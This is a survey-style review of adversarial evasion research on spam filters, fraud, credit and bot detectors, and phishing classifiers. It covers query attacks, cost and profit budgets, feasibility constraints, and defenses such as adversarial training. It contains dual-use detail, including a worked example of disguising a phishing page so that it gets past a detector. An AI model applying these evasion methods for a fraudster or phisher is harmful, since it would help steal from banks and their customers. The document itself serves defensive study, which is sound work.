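Spammers rarely see a filter's weights, but many can open an account behind the filter and find out which of their own messages arrive. Lowd and Meek asked for the minimum cost at which such an attacker could get a message through. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter flags and one that it lets through, and can submit any other message but learns only whether the filter flags it. The cost is linear and follows the weighted l1 norm from the first section, where pᵢ is the price of moving feature i one unit away from its value in the message that would sell best.

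They call an attack efficient if the number of queries grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The attacker only needs to find one message that gets through at close to the minimal evasion cost, which doesn't require reconstructing the whole filter.

Against a linear classifier whose features can take any numerical value, the attacker can do this as follows:

1. Change the flagged message one feature at a time to match the one that got through. When the label flips, the feature that just changed must have a nonzero weight.
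2. Adjust that feature by smaller and smaller amounts until the message sits almost exactly on the threshold, then move it a known distance away.
3. From there, move each of the other features separately until the label flips. The shorter the distance, the larger that feature's weight.
4. Go back to the original message and change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to price.

One feature is enough because each dollar spent on feature i lowers the score by |wᵢ|/pᵢ, where wᵢ is its weight and pᵢ is its price per unit, so the attacker does best to spend everything on the feature with the highest rate. Suppose the score is 6 above the threshold. A feature with weight 3 and a price of $1 per unit has to move 2 units, which costs $2. A feature with weight 4 and a price of $2 per unit has to move only 1.5 units, but that costs $3. Lowd and Meek prove that the attacker can get as close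 to the minimum cost as desired with a polynomial number of queries. The argument assumes that the chosen feature can move as far as necessary. Many real features can't, and once the best one reaches its limit, the attacker has to pay to change others.

Words are either present or absent, and for such Boolean features Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a target. For example, suppose a filter has features with weights 3, 5, 9 and 0.5, and flags any message whose total is above 8. The fourth feature matters because 3 + 5 is exactly 8, so adding 0.5 gets the message flagged. If the threshold were 7, the fourth feature would never change the label, because no combination of the other weights adds up to 7.

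But the attacker doesn't need to know which features matter. If every change costs the same, a simple procedure finds a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts with the message that got through and lists every way it differs from the ideal spam. As long as the message still gets through, the attacker undoes unnecessary changes and replaces pairs of changes with single new ones. The attacker stops when neither step is possible. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, at least one of its changes would be powerful enough to replace two of the weakest on the attacker's list, so the procedure would not have stopped.

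This guarantee doesn't hold when changes have different prices. In the three-feature detector, suppose the attacker starts with all three features off and tries to undo the changes in alphabetical order. The attacker can turn a and b back on and still evade detection, so only c stays off. This is the fewest changes possible, but it costs $10, while the cheapest disguise costs $5. If c cost $100, the attacker would pay twenty times the minimum.

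Lowd and Meek tried the procedure on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labeled. One was naive Bayes. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but fits them directly to separate spam from legitimate mail. Each changed word cost 1. The medians over successful runs were:

| Filter | Words the attacker could change | Words changed | Cost relative to the optimum | Queries |
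|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 |

No successful run cost more than 1.5 times the optimum, compared with the proven limit of 2 times. However, the attacker failed to find a usable starting point in 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, and the medians exclude these runs. The shorter word list cut queries by about 90% and added only a few words to each message.

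Lowd and Meek also suggest limits on how many test emails a spammer would send. Sending 100,000 would be reasonable to get 10 million messages past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Sending test emails lets a spammer add fewer words to each message. A spammer who sends none can compare word frequencies in public text and public spam, and would get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes by adding the 112 most promising words. After about 62,000 test emails, 29 words would be enough. For the maximum entropy filter, the spammer would need 149 words without test emails and 9 after about 69,000. This filter was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but it gave some words very large weights, so a spammer who can find those words needs only a few of them.

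Frequent retraining was the only defense that Lowd and Meek found effective. Under their strongest attack, the naive Bayes filter caught 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter caught 99.9% less. After retraining on disguised messages, both filters caught about as much spam as they had before the attack. The spammer in this test kept using the same word list, so the result holds only as long as filter owners retrain faster than spammers find new words. A spammer who keeps up would probably produce something like the oscillation in the repeated game.

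*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends the query attack to any classifier for which either the flagged inputs or the ones that get through form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two members stays inside the set. Its method searches for a small change that evades the classifier without estimating the classifier's weights, and it needs fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's attack on linear classifiers.

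Inserting words still works against neural networks. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) note that most earlier spam studies tested inserted words on older types of filter. They test six deep-learning filters and also change single characters and whole sentences. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025), filters built on the language models BERT and GPT-2 failed to flag any spam when the attacker put the chosen words at the start of the email, but the same words had less effect further down. The knapsack formulation therefore doesn't fit these filters, because it assumes that each word lowers the score by a fixed amount wherever it appears. Every change still counts against the spammer's budget, but the spammer needs another way to find the disguise that uses the least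 of it.

### Words that can stand in for one another

Adding up a separate price for each changed word, as a linear cost function does, can also overstate the cost of disguising spam. Replacing "money" with "cash" counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, even though the advertisement remains just as effective. Li and Vorobeychik call this feature cross-substitution in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014). Their cost function groups each feature with its possible replacements, such as synonyms or misspellings, and uses the cost of the cheapest substitution in the group. On Enron emails, attacks cost much less under this function than under the linear one, and the difference grew with the size of the groups, so a defender using linear prices would have overestimated the filter's security.

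Substitution also makes it risky to drop features that contribute little to accuracy. Developers often do this because a model with too many features may fit accidents of the training data. Suppose a filter gives 2 points each to "free", "money" and "cash", and flags any message with 4 or more, including "free money" and "free cash". If "cash" is rare in the training data, the developer may drop it with almost no loss of accuracy on past mail. A spammer can then replace "money" with "cash", which keeps the meaning but lowers the score from 4 to 2, so the message gets through.

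Li and Vorobeychik tested this with four types of classifier, using the 5 to 1,000 word features from the Enron emails whose frequency differed most between spam and legitimate mail. For each type, the number of features that gave the lowest error tended to be higher under attack than on unaltered mail. This was also true with linear prices, and substitution could increase the extra error. In their 2018 paper, error rose further as they let the attacker alter two, three and then four letters of a word.

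One remedy is to merge each group into a single feature that records whether any of its members is present, so that swapping "money" for "cash" doesn't change the filter's input. This often beat earlier game-based defenses on the Enron emails but did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. It also requires the developer to anticipate which substitutes spammers will use.

The other remedy is to choose the filter's weights by anticipating each spammer's best response. This is called a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the others react. In the 2014 paper, this approach had lower error than the alternatives on all three datasets, and its filters used more features as the spammer's query budget grew. But the exact optimization could handle only dozens of features. Li and Vorobeychik later approximated it with a loop that trains a filter, finds the spammer's best response to it, adds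 the disguised messages to the training data, and repeats until no new disguises appear. The loop usually took 5 to 20 rounds and worked with thousands of features. It can use any attack model, including one with substitution prices, but its theoretical guarantee fails if real spammers find better disguises than the simulated ones.

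## The case for budgets in money: fraud, credit and bot detection

Early simulations measured spammers' budgets in words, characters or arbitrary points. Card fraudsters spend money on many of their changes, because stolen cards, email accounts and SIM cards all have a market price. In a 2023 security conference paper, Kireev and colleagues used such prices to revive the cost-based view of attacks for modern classifiers. Their paper is the fullest modern version of that view and includes an attack, a defense and a measure of the attacker's profit.

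They argue against norms partly because it is hard to decide whether swapping an Android phone for an iPhone is imperceptible. They also argue that imperceptibility might not matter, even if somebody could define it for payments. A fraudster who raises a payment from $200 to $2,000 and still gets it past the detector has made an obvious change and stolen ten times as much. A test that allows only slight changes would miss this attack.

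For similar reasons, papers that argue for budgets in money require the altered input only to be feasible, not to keep its true class. This is convincing for fraud, since a stolen card is still stolen whichever phone sends the payment, but less convincing for credit. If an applicant really does raise their income, the bank may be right to approve the loan, yet this definition still counts the approval as a successful attack.

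### A fixed budget or a required profit

In Kireev and colleagues' example, a fraudster wants to get a $267 payment past a detector. Switching the card from Visa to MasterCard costs $20, changing the recipient's email to a Gmail address costs $0.50, and changing the billing country from Italy to the UK costs $14. All three together cost $34.50.

A cost-bounded attacker has the same budget B for every input and accepts any change that works within it:

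find x' in F(x) that the model lets through, with c(x, x') ≤ B

With a budget of $30, this attacker could afford a new card or a new billing country, not both. But the attacker would also spend up to $30 to disguise a $28 payment, and could lose money.

A utility-bounded attacker cares about profit instead. The gain g(x') is what a successful attack brings in, here the amount of the payment. The utility is the gain minus the cost, and the attacker goes ahead only if it reaches a required profit τ (tau):

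g(x') − c(x, x') ≥ τ

Now assume that the changes don't affect the gain, so g(x') = g(x). Rearranging gives

c(x, x') ≤ g(x) − τ

The right-hand side is a separate budget for each input, B(x), which Kireev and colleagues write as ε(x). If the fraudster wants at least $50 in profit, the budget is $217 for the $267 payment and nothing for the $28 one. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer also weighed cost against gain, but their experiment assigned the same value to every spam message that got through.

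The attacker's gain can account for the risk of getting caught. A 10% chance of a $500 loss lowers the gain by $50, which makes the budget smaller.

Neither attacker needs to find the cheapest or most profitable change. Kireev and colleagues also tried an attacker who maximizes profit within a fixed budget, but in preliminary experiments this attacker's results barely differed from the cost-bounded attacker's.

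### Searching for an affordable change

Gradient attacks need features that can change by small amounts, which rules out categorical features such as card type. Kireev and colleagues therefore treat the attack as a search through a graph. Each feasible input is a node, and an edge joins any two inputs that differ in exactly one feature. The edge's weight is the price of that change, and the prices of changes to different features add up. The full graph is enormous, but the program builds only the parts it reaches. For numerical features, it considers a grid of values. A coarse grid makes the search faster but may miss a cheaper change between two grid points.

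Their algorithm, Universal Greedy, repeats three steps:

1. List the inputs that differ from the current one in a single feature and are still within the budget.
2. For each, divide the increase in the model's confidence in the answer the attacker wants by the price of the change.
3. Move to the input with the highest ratio, and stop if the model now gives that answer.

This greedy attack uses the points-per-dollar rule that overpaid in one version of the three-feature detector. Kireev and colleagues measured how much it overpays in practice by comparing it with uniform-cost search, which examines inputs in order of price and so always finds the cheapest successful one. On a set of card payments, the greedy attack cost an average of 1.03 times the minimum against TabNet, a neural network designed for data in tables. Across three types of model, the average was 1.80 times the minimum and the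 median was 1, so at least half of the attacks were as cheap as possible. A few cost more than 100 times the minimum, and a defender who relied on the greedy search alone would overestimate how expensive those inputs were to disguise.

A wider search that kept 10 or 100 candidates at each step took longer and succeeded about as often within a fixed budget. The greedy search also succeeded more often, and at lower cost, than a version of PGD adapted to the same prices, even though PGD could use the model's gradients. Kireev and colleagues had to build that version themselves, and they acknowledge that a fully fair comparison with earlier attacks isn't possible because those attacks use different cost models.

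The search needs the model's score but not its gradients, so it also works on decision trees. But it may evaluate the model thousands of times for one input. A bank that only accepts or declines payments doesn't reveal those scores, so a fraudster would probably have to run the search on a substitute model.

### What the attacks earned

Kireev and colleagues chose three public datasets where an attacker would have something to gain:

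| Dataset | Inputs | Examples of prices | Gain from success |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | More than 3,400 Twitter accounts, human or automated | Likes or retweets per tweet $0.025, number of tweets $2 | Number of followers |
| IEEECIS | About 600,000 card and online payments | Device $0.10, email domain $0.20, card type $20 | Amount of the payment |
| HomeCredit | About 300,000 loan applicants | Hour of application $0.10, phone number $10, education $1,000 | Amount of the loan |

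The attacker could change 28 of the 33 features on HomeCredit, but only the three in the table on IEEECIS. Some prices came from darknet markets, and others were rough guesses, such as $1,000 for a fake university diploma.

They attacked logistic regression, gradient-boosted decision trees and TabNet. The success rates below are averages over the three, for models without any defense:

| Dataset | Attacker's limit on each input | Success rate |
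|---|---|---|
| IEEECIS | $10 | 45.3% |
| IEEECIS | $30 | 56.6% |
| IEEECIS | At least break even | 56.2% |
| TwitterBot | $1,000 | 80.2% |
| TwitterBot | $10,000 | 85.4% |
| TwitterBot | At least break even | 21.6% |

The bot detector looks very weak against an attacker who will spend $1,000 on any account, but most of those attacks would cost more than they bring in. The 21.6% is only a rough guide, because subtracting a price in dollars from a number of followers treats each follower as worth a dollar.

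On IEEECIS, the cost-bounded attack was most profitable against TabNet. It could disguise close to 100% of the test payments, for an average profit of $125 per successful attack. The attack's success rate was at least 50 percentage points lower against logistic regression, but that model classified only 62% of unaltered payments correctly. On HomeCredit, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000, depending on the model.

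These profits count the whole payment or loan as income, without subtracting the cost of failed attempts or any part of the loan that the borrower repays. They are therefore closer to the amount at stake than to what a criminal would earn.

### Leaving out the features that attackers can change

An owner can defend a model very simply by replacing every changeable feature with zero, both in training and in use. An attacker who can change only those features then has no effect on the output. Kireev and colleagues used this as a baseline for judging their own defense:

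| Dataset | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy with changeable features masked | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | 0.775 | 0.773 | 0.566 |
| IEEECIS | 0.755 | 0.685 | 0.500 |
| HomeCredit | 0.680 | 0.556 | 0.501 |

On TwitterBot, masking barely reduces the model's accuracy, so the owner may as well do it. Kireev and colleagues didn't test any other defense there because there was no room for improvement. Masking removes about 27% of the model's advantage over the random baseline on IEEECIS and about 69% on HomeCredit. A more elaborate defense is worth using only if it is more accurate than the masked model.

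Image researchers have no equivalent baseline, because their attacker can change every pixel, and masking the changeable features would leave nothing to classify. For tabular data, the baseline takes little compute, and a defense must beat it to be considered useful. But masking the features listed as changeable doesn't help if a fraudster finds a way to alter a feature that the owner thought was fixed.

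### Training against a budget

Kireev and colleagues used adversarial training to keep some of the information in the changeable features. The graph search took 1 to 10 seconds per input, which was too slow for training. One pass over 100,000 inputs would take between 28 hours and 12 days if the program handled them one at a time, and the training on IEEECIS used 400 passes. They needed an attack that could use gradients, which meant turning categories into numbers that can change gradually.

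One-hot encoding does this by giving each possible value its own entry. If the only card types are Visa and MasterCard, Visa becomes (1, 0) and MasterCard becomes (0, 1). During training, the attacker may also use points in between, such as (0.5, 0.5), which corresponds to no real card. The relaxed cost of changing a categorical feature is

(the price of the cheapest change to that feature) × ½ ‖x̄' − x̄‖₁

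where x̄ and x̄' are the encoded values before and after. A complete switch from Visa to MasterCard has an l1 size of 2, so at $20 per switch its relaxed cost is 20 × ½ × 2 = $20. Moving only to (0.5, 0.5) costs $10.

The relaxed cost of a real change is never more than its true cost, because the formula uses the cheapest option for each feature. The same is true of the total across features, so the region that the training attack searches includes every altered input a real attacker could afford.

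However, the region also contains many inputs that no attacker could produce or afford. Suppose a Gmail address costs $0.50 and an address from a small internet provider costs $6. The relaxed price is $0.50 for both, so an attacker with $1 appears able to buy either one. The model learns to ignore differences that a real attacker couldn't exploit, which can lower its accuracy for no benefit. Covering every real attack also doesn't guarantee safety, because PGD may fail to find the worst point in the region.

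After each gradient step, the program projects the change back onto the set of affordable changes, which is a weighted l1 ball. The nearest point in that ball is

new δᵢ = sign(δᵢ) · max(|δᵢ| − λwᵢ, 0)

Here δᵢ is the proposed change to feature i, wᵢ is its price per unit, and the program chooses λ so that the total cost equals the budget. Suppose two features cost $1 and $3 per unit, and the gradient step gives changes of 2 and 1, which would cost $5. If the budget is $2, λ is 0.3, and the changes shrink to 1.7 and 0.1, which cost $1.70 and $0.30. The change to the $3 feature shrinks by three times as much as the change to the $1 feature.

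Numerical features can have one price for an increase and another for a decrease. A suitable encoding can also accommodate some prices that aren't proportional to the size of the change. For example, HomeCredit includes credit scores from outside agencies, which people can raise by paying someone with good credit to share an account ("piggybacking"). Kireev and colleagues assume that each deal costs $10,000 and moves the score halfway to its maximum of 1, so going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95. If the program stores log₂(1 − score) instead of the score, every deal changes the feature by one unit, and the ordinary projection works.

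Training against a utility-bounded attacker uses the same procedure with a different budget for each input, g(x) − τ, or zero if that is negative. This protects the model most on the largest payments and loans.

### Defending against the wrong kind of attacker

Kireev and colleagues trained TabNet models against each kind of attacker and then attacked them with both. Training worked fairly well when the defender had correctly anticipated the attacker. On both datasets, a cost-bounded attacker could make a substantial profit only by spending more than the defender had assumed. A defender who trained against a $10 budget still lost heavily to an attacker with $1,000.

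The results varied more when the defender trained against the wrong kind of attacker. On IEEECIS, training against a fixed budget also helped against attackers who wanted a profit, but with a training budget of $30, accuracy fell so much that the masked model was the better choice. On HomeCredit, fixed-budget training did little to hinder profit-seeking attackers. In some settings, including a training budget of $4,000, they made a higher average profit than they did against the undefended model.

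This is probably because a fixed budget gives every loan the same protection, and an attacker who stands to gain several hundred thousand dollars can easily spend more than $4,000. The rise in average profit is harder to interpret because the average covers only successful attacks. For example, if two attacks would earn $100,000 and $500,000 and a defense blocks the smaller one, the average profit rises from $300,000 to $500,000, although the total loss falls. The weak protection on HomeCredit is therefore better supported than the claim that training made matters worse.

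Training against attackers who require a minimum profit improved robustness to both kinds of attacker on both datasets. On HomeCredit, even a model trained only against attackers who wanted at least $1 million in profit cut attackers' success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy. Kireev and colleagues recommend this kind of training when the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants. Against cost-bounded attackers with small budgets, however, fixed-budget training gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness.

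All these experiments assume that the attacker can't change the gain. That excludes the attack that Kireev and colleagues used to argue against imperceptibility, in which a fraudster raises a payment from $200 to $2,000. They relaxed the assumption in an extra test on IEEECIS, where the attacker could raise the payment at a cost of $1 for each additional dollar. Both kinds of training still helped, but for profit-based training the strength of the defense was no longer clearly related to the attacker's success. This was still a mild test, because an attacker who pays a dollar to steal another dollar gains nothing directly from the increase, and real fraudsters may be able to enter a larger amount for free.

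The experiments also treat changeable features as independent. HomeCredit has separate features for whether applicants live in the city where they are registered, whether they work in the city where they are registered, and whether they work in the city where they live. If the first and third are true, the second must be true, but the attack can change any one of them for $100 without changing the other two. Some of the successful attacks may therefore describe applicants who couldn't exist.

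The defense also depends on good estimates of the attacker's prices, budget and gains. Kireev and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They tested the defense on two datasets, with largely hypothetical prices, so the exact dollar figures matter less than the comparison between the two kinds of training.

### A tighter relaxation, and defenses for decision trees

Later that year, *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) introduced Cat-PGD, a version of the original training method meant to reduce its excess caution. Cat-PGD keeps a separate price for each change instead of using the cheapest one for all of them. It also requires the entries for each feature to add up to 1, so the attacker simulated in training can still use a card that is half Visa and half MasterCard, but not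 one that is fully both. It alternates between projecting onto this set and projecting onto the weighted l1 ball until the change satisfies both limits.

Separate prices matter for features such as the email domain in IEEECIS. A fraudster can buy a Yahoo address for $0.12, but an EarthLink address requires an internet contract that costs about $50, and new customers can't get an rr.com address. An rr.com address is therefore good evidence of an honest customer, and a model trained with the correct prices can keep using it. Cat-PGD had higher accuracy than the original method on all three datasets in the study, on unaltered inputs and under attack.

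The results for TabNet, with the graph search as the attack, were:

| Dataset and attacker's budget | Ordinary training, unaltered inputs | Ordinary training, under attack | Cat-PGD, unaltered inputs | Cat-PGD, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEECIS, $10 | 79.0% | 40.1% | 74.9% | 72.6% |
| Bank account fraud, $1 | 75.5% | 48.3% | 70.9% | 70.4% |
| Simulated card payments, $100 | 83.1% | 70.6% | 72.8% | 72.6% |

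On IEEECIS, Cat-PGD is more accurate even under attack than the 68.5% the earlier study got by masking, although the two studies prepared the data differently. On the simulated card payments, the training seems not to be worthwhile, because it lowers ordinary accuracy by 10.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by only 2. If all errors are equally bad, it helps only when attackers alter more than about 84% of the inputs they could.

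Banks often prefer decision trees for this kind of data, but trees have no gradients to use in adversarial training. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore train a neural network first. Its first layer turns each category into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and they train these embeddings so that cheap swaps between categories make little difference. They then merge categories whose embeddings are very close and train an ordinary tree model on the result. This resembles the spam defense that merged "money" and "cash" into one feature, but here the training finds the groups. On IEEECIS, the accuracy of a random forest under attack rose from 48.0% to 81.0%, while its accuracy on unaltered payments fell from 83.6% to 81.0%. The defended model was thus as accurate under attack as without one, which suggests that attackers with $10 could afford almost no changes that would fool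 it.

### Few researchers have adopted budgets in money

Most research on tabular data still uses norms. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 34 used a norm in the attack's objective, and only one measured success by the money a bank lost. They also found no public code for the original graph-search attack, though the follow-up study released its code.

Newer work on finance also mostly uses norms to limit changes. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) uses an l-infinity radius of 0.05 and rules out changes to fixed or closely audited fields. In *FraudBench* (2026), Zeng, Bi and colleagues use a radius of 0.1 on four financial datasets, including IEEE-CIS. They describe this as a stress test rather than a model of what attacks cost, and leave budgets based on money and profit to future work. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also uses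 an l-infinity limit and lets the attacker change every feature. The phishing study by Allagan and colleagues is a recent exception. It uses uniform-cost search to find the attack that takes the least time and effort, but doesn't measure either in dollars.

Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) make the most direct criticism in *CaFA*. They agree that cost differs from imperceptibility, but object that somebody has to set the prices by hand for every new application. Their own attack automatically measures the size of a change from the number of features altered and how far each one moves on a standardized scale. This makes it easy to apply to a new dataset, but leaves out differences in price. In the first study's price list, a new card costs 100 times as much as a new email address, yet each counts as one changed feature. Ben-Tov and colleagues also adjust each altered input to fit rules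 that they extract from the data, including the relations between features that Kireev and colleagues left out.

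## The case for putting feasibility first

An attack program can write almost any numbers into a table of features, including numbers that describe nothing real. Ben-Tov and colleagues give the example of a web page where 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites. No phisher can put such a page online, even though a phishing detector might misclassify those values and the change might be within the budget.

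Some researchers want to determine which altered inputs could exist before anyone sets a budget, because testing on impossible records can mislead the model's owner. The test may report failures that no attacker could cause, or the attack may search impossible records and miss the possible ones.

### From a list of features back to a web page

No general method turns an altered list of features back into a working web page. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2020), Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions that a real attack has to meet. For a phishing page that imitates a company's login screen, they are:

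- The attacker needs a way to make the edit. A phisher can rewrite the page's code, but can't make its domain name two years older by tomorrow.
- The page must keep its function, which is to collect passwords and send them to the phisher.
- It must stay plausible to people who look at it.
- The edit must survive preprocessing, meaning any cleaning that the defender does before computing the features.

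An edit aimed at one feature often changes others too, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Suppose a page has 10 links, four of them to other sites, and the phisher wants to lower the share of external links from 40% to 20%. Adding 10 internal links does this, but it also doubles the number of links and makes the page longer. If δ is the intended change and η is the side effect, the detector reads

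x' = x + δ + η

and the attack works only if the detector misclassifies the sum. A detector that distrusts long pages might still flag this one.

Ben-Tov and colleagues carried out such an attack on a real phishing page. Following their program's recipe, they lengthened the web address from 112 to 113 characters, reduced the digits in it from 15 to 14, and added code that sends form data by email, placing it in a function that the page never runs. The page looked and worked as before, and their detector let it through. The attack is weakest on the fourth condition, since a defender who removed unused code before running the detector would also remove the email code.

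### What valid records have in common

Building a real page for every test takes a lot of manual work. Most researchers instead stay in feature space and write down integrity constraints, which are rules that valid records obey. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, use constraints on loans, phishing addresses, hospital records and network traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers). The main kinds are:

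| Kind | Example | As a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed feature | A borrower can't edit a credit bureau's records | x'ᵢ = xᵢ |
| Range or type | A network packet holds at most 1,500 bytes | x'ᵢ ≤ 1,500 |
| One-way change | A botnet's operator can't reduce the number of connections | x'ᵢ ≥ xᵢ |
| Relation | A site's hostname can't be longer than its full web address | x'ᵢ ≤ x'ⱼ |

A penalty function can express the first three kinds of constraint by giving forbidden changes an infinite penalty. If it only adds up a separate penalty for each feature, it can't express relations between features, because whether one change is possible depends on the others.

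Relations can be very restrictive. The loan records that Zeng and colleagues used in FraudBench, their benchmark for financial models, include the amount L, the monthly interest rate r, the number of months t and the monthly payment, which must satisfy

payment = L · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month for 36 months has a payment of $332.14. An attack that lowers the amount to $9,000 must also lower the payment to $298.93. An attack that adjusts the four numbers independently will almost never satisfy the payment formula.

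### One changed payment, many changed features

Fraud detectors add another complication because they also use totals and averages computed from a customer's history. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, attacked a detector with about 250 such features. Their attack changes only the inputs a fraudster controls, then updates everything that depends on them.

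Suppose $1,200 has been charged to a card in the last hour, including the current payment of $100. If a fraudster lowers that payment to $50, the hourly total falls to $1,150, and any ratio based on the total changes too. An attack that changes the computed features directly could raise the number of payments in the last 24 hours from 5 to 12. To produce that count, the fraudster would have to move other payments into the same period, which would change other totals too.

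A single action can change many features. When a fraudster switches to another stolen card, the totals for the old card all disappear and the count of recent payments goes back to 1. An l0 limit on the detector's features would count this as many changes. Melo and colleagues therefore assign costs to the fraudster's actions, and the cost is far higher for a new card than for a disguised location.

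Some of the updates are approximate, because moving a payment in time changes which other payments fall within the last hour or week, and recomputing every total would make training too slow. For busy merchants, the program looks up the average total at the new time. For groups with few payments, a separate model estimates the new totals. The team dropped the features it couldn't estimate well, which barely affected the detector's accuracy.

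In tests on a payment network's private data, even random search fooled the detector in 20% to 80% of cases, depending on the cost limit. Attacks succeeded much more often once the limit allowed a new card. Training on the propagated attacks lowered performance on unaltered payments by 4% to 7%, but prevented a drop of about 30% under moderate attacks.

### Repairing the record during the attack

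Gradient attacks tend to break relations between features because they change many features at once. An earlier method, CPGD, adds a penalty for each broken rule to the quantity the attack optimizes. If a record has a hostname of 30 characters in a web address of 25, the penalty could be 5. In tests by Simonetto and colleagues, CPGD had almost no effect, and on loan data it didn't lower the accuracy of any of five models.

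They suspected that its steps followed a rigid schedule and that it got stuck among invalid records. Their replacement, CAPGD, makes two attempts, one from the original record and one from a random point within the radius. Each attempt repeats these operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the model's loss minus the penalties for broken rules.
2. Take a step in that direction and project back onto the allowed radius.
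3. Combine this step with the previous one, using weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and project again.
4. Repair the record. Wherever a rule says that one feature equals a formula, overwrite that feature with the formula's value.
5. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps helped, or if the best result has stopped improving.

In the loan example, the repair step recalculates the monthly payment after each change to the amount. It can't fix inequalities, such as the limit on a hostname's length, so those still depend on the penalty.

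CAPGD takes seconds but often fails. MOEVA, an older and slower attack, uses a genetic algorithm that combines and mutates a population of altered records, then selects those that come closest to fooling the model with a small change and few broken rules. CAA runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD failed.

The table shows how accurately TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, classifies records from the class an attacker would want to disguise. An altered record that breaks a rule counts as a failed attack.

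| Data | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 93.4% | 88.5% | 19.3% | 17.5% | 11.0% |
| Loans | 67.4% | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Botnet traffic | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hospital patients | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% |

The botnet data has 360 rules, and neither gradient attack found a valid adversarial example against TabNet under them, but the genetic search fooled the model every time. A tester who used only the gradient attacks would have wrongly concluded that the rules made the model safe. Two of the other four models kept most or some of their accuracy against 100 rounds of search but lost all of it after 1,000. The remaining two also withstood the longer search, though a better attack might still defeat them.

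All these attacks also had to stay within an l2 radius of 0.5. A researcher can combine feasibility rules with a norm or with prices, but the rules don't replace a budget.

Penalties can work better when the attack adjusts their weights as it runs. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) does this with a separate weight for each rule. Its main attack looks for a single change that fools the model on many records at once, so the attacker doesn't need to see each record in advance. The attack raised success rates by 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points over the best earlier method and ran at least 45 times faster. The method requires every rule to be a formula smooth enough to have a gradient.

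### Learning the rules from data

The attacks above need somebody to write the rules. CaFA, the system by Ben-Tov and colleagues, learns the relations from past records. Its goal is to find a change δ such that

the model misclassifies x + δ

x + δ satisfies every rule in the set T

cost(δ) ≤ B

CaFA measures the size of a change with two norms. The first is a standardized l-infinity norm, the largest value of |δᵢ|/Rᵢ, where δᵢ is the change to numerical feature i and Rᵢ is that feature's range. CaFA caps this norm at 1/30, so a feature that runs from 0 to 300 can move by at most 10. The second is the l0 norm, the number of features changed, which CaFA reduces as far as it can. Only the l0 norm covers categorical features, because there is no distance between categories.

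CaFA first mines denial constraints, which are lists of conditions that can't all hold for the same pair of records. For example, a rule for a bank's marketing data might be that two clients can't have the same number of earlier contacts but different outcomes from the last campaign. CaFA tests an altered record by comparing it with a stored one. If the stored client had no earlier contacts and an outcome of "unknown", any altered record with no earlier contacts must also have the outcome "unknown". The mining program keeps a rule even if up to 1% of the training data violates it, so that a few faulty records don't eliminate a useful rule. CaFA then ranks the rules and uses the best 5,000.

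The attack itself, TabPGD, adapts PGD to tables:

1. Start from a random valid point near the original record.
2. Move each numerical feature by a step proportional to its range, in the direction that raises the loss, and round features that must be whole numbers.
3. For each categorical feature, add up the gradients from all steps so far and switch to the category with the largest total.
4. Bring any feature that has moved too far back within its limits, and stop if the model makes an error.

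An outer loop then reduces the number of changed features. It scores each feature by gᵢδᵢ/Rᵢ, an estimate of how much its change contributed to the attack. It then permanently resets the lowest-scoring feature to its original value and runs TabPGD again.

The resulting record may still break some of the mined rules, so CaFA passes it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. CaFA lets the solver change only some of the features, starting with those that appear in the fewest rules, and looks for the smallest number of features that makes the record valid.

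The solver knows nothing about the model, so its repairs can undo the attack. On phishing data, TabPGD with the outer loop fooled a neural network 94.0% of the time, but only 47.4% of its attempts both fooled the network and satisfied the rules. After the solver's repairs, the network misclassified just 63.5% of the records, but the share that met both conditions rose to 58.5%. This share is the feasible success rate. For the same kind of network on three datasets, the rates were:

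| Attack | Phishing | Bank marketing | Census income |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.3% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| CPGD | 3.4% | 10.9% | 25.4% |
| MOEVA | 43.5% | 8.8% | 20.5% |
| CaFA | 58.5% | 27.3% | 32.4% |

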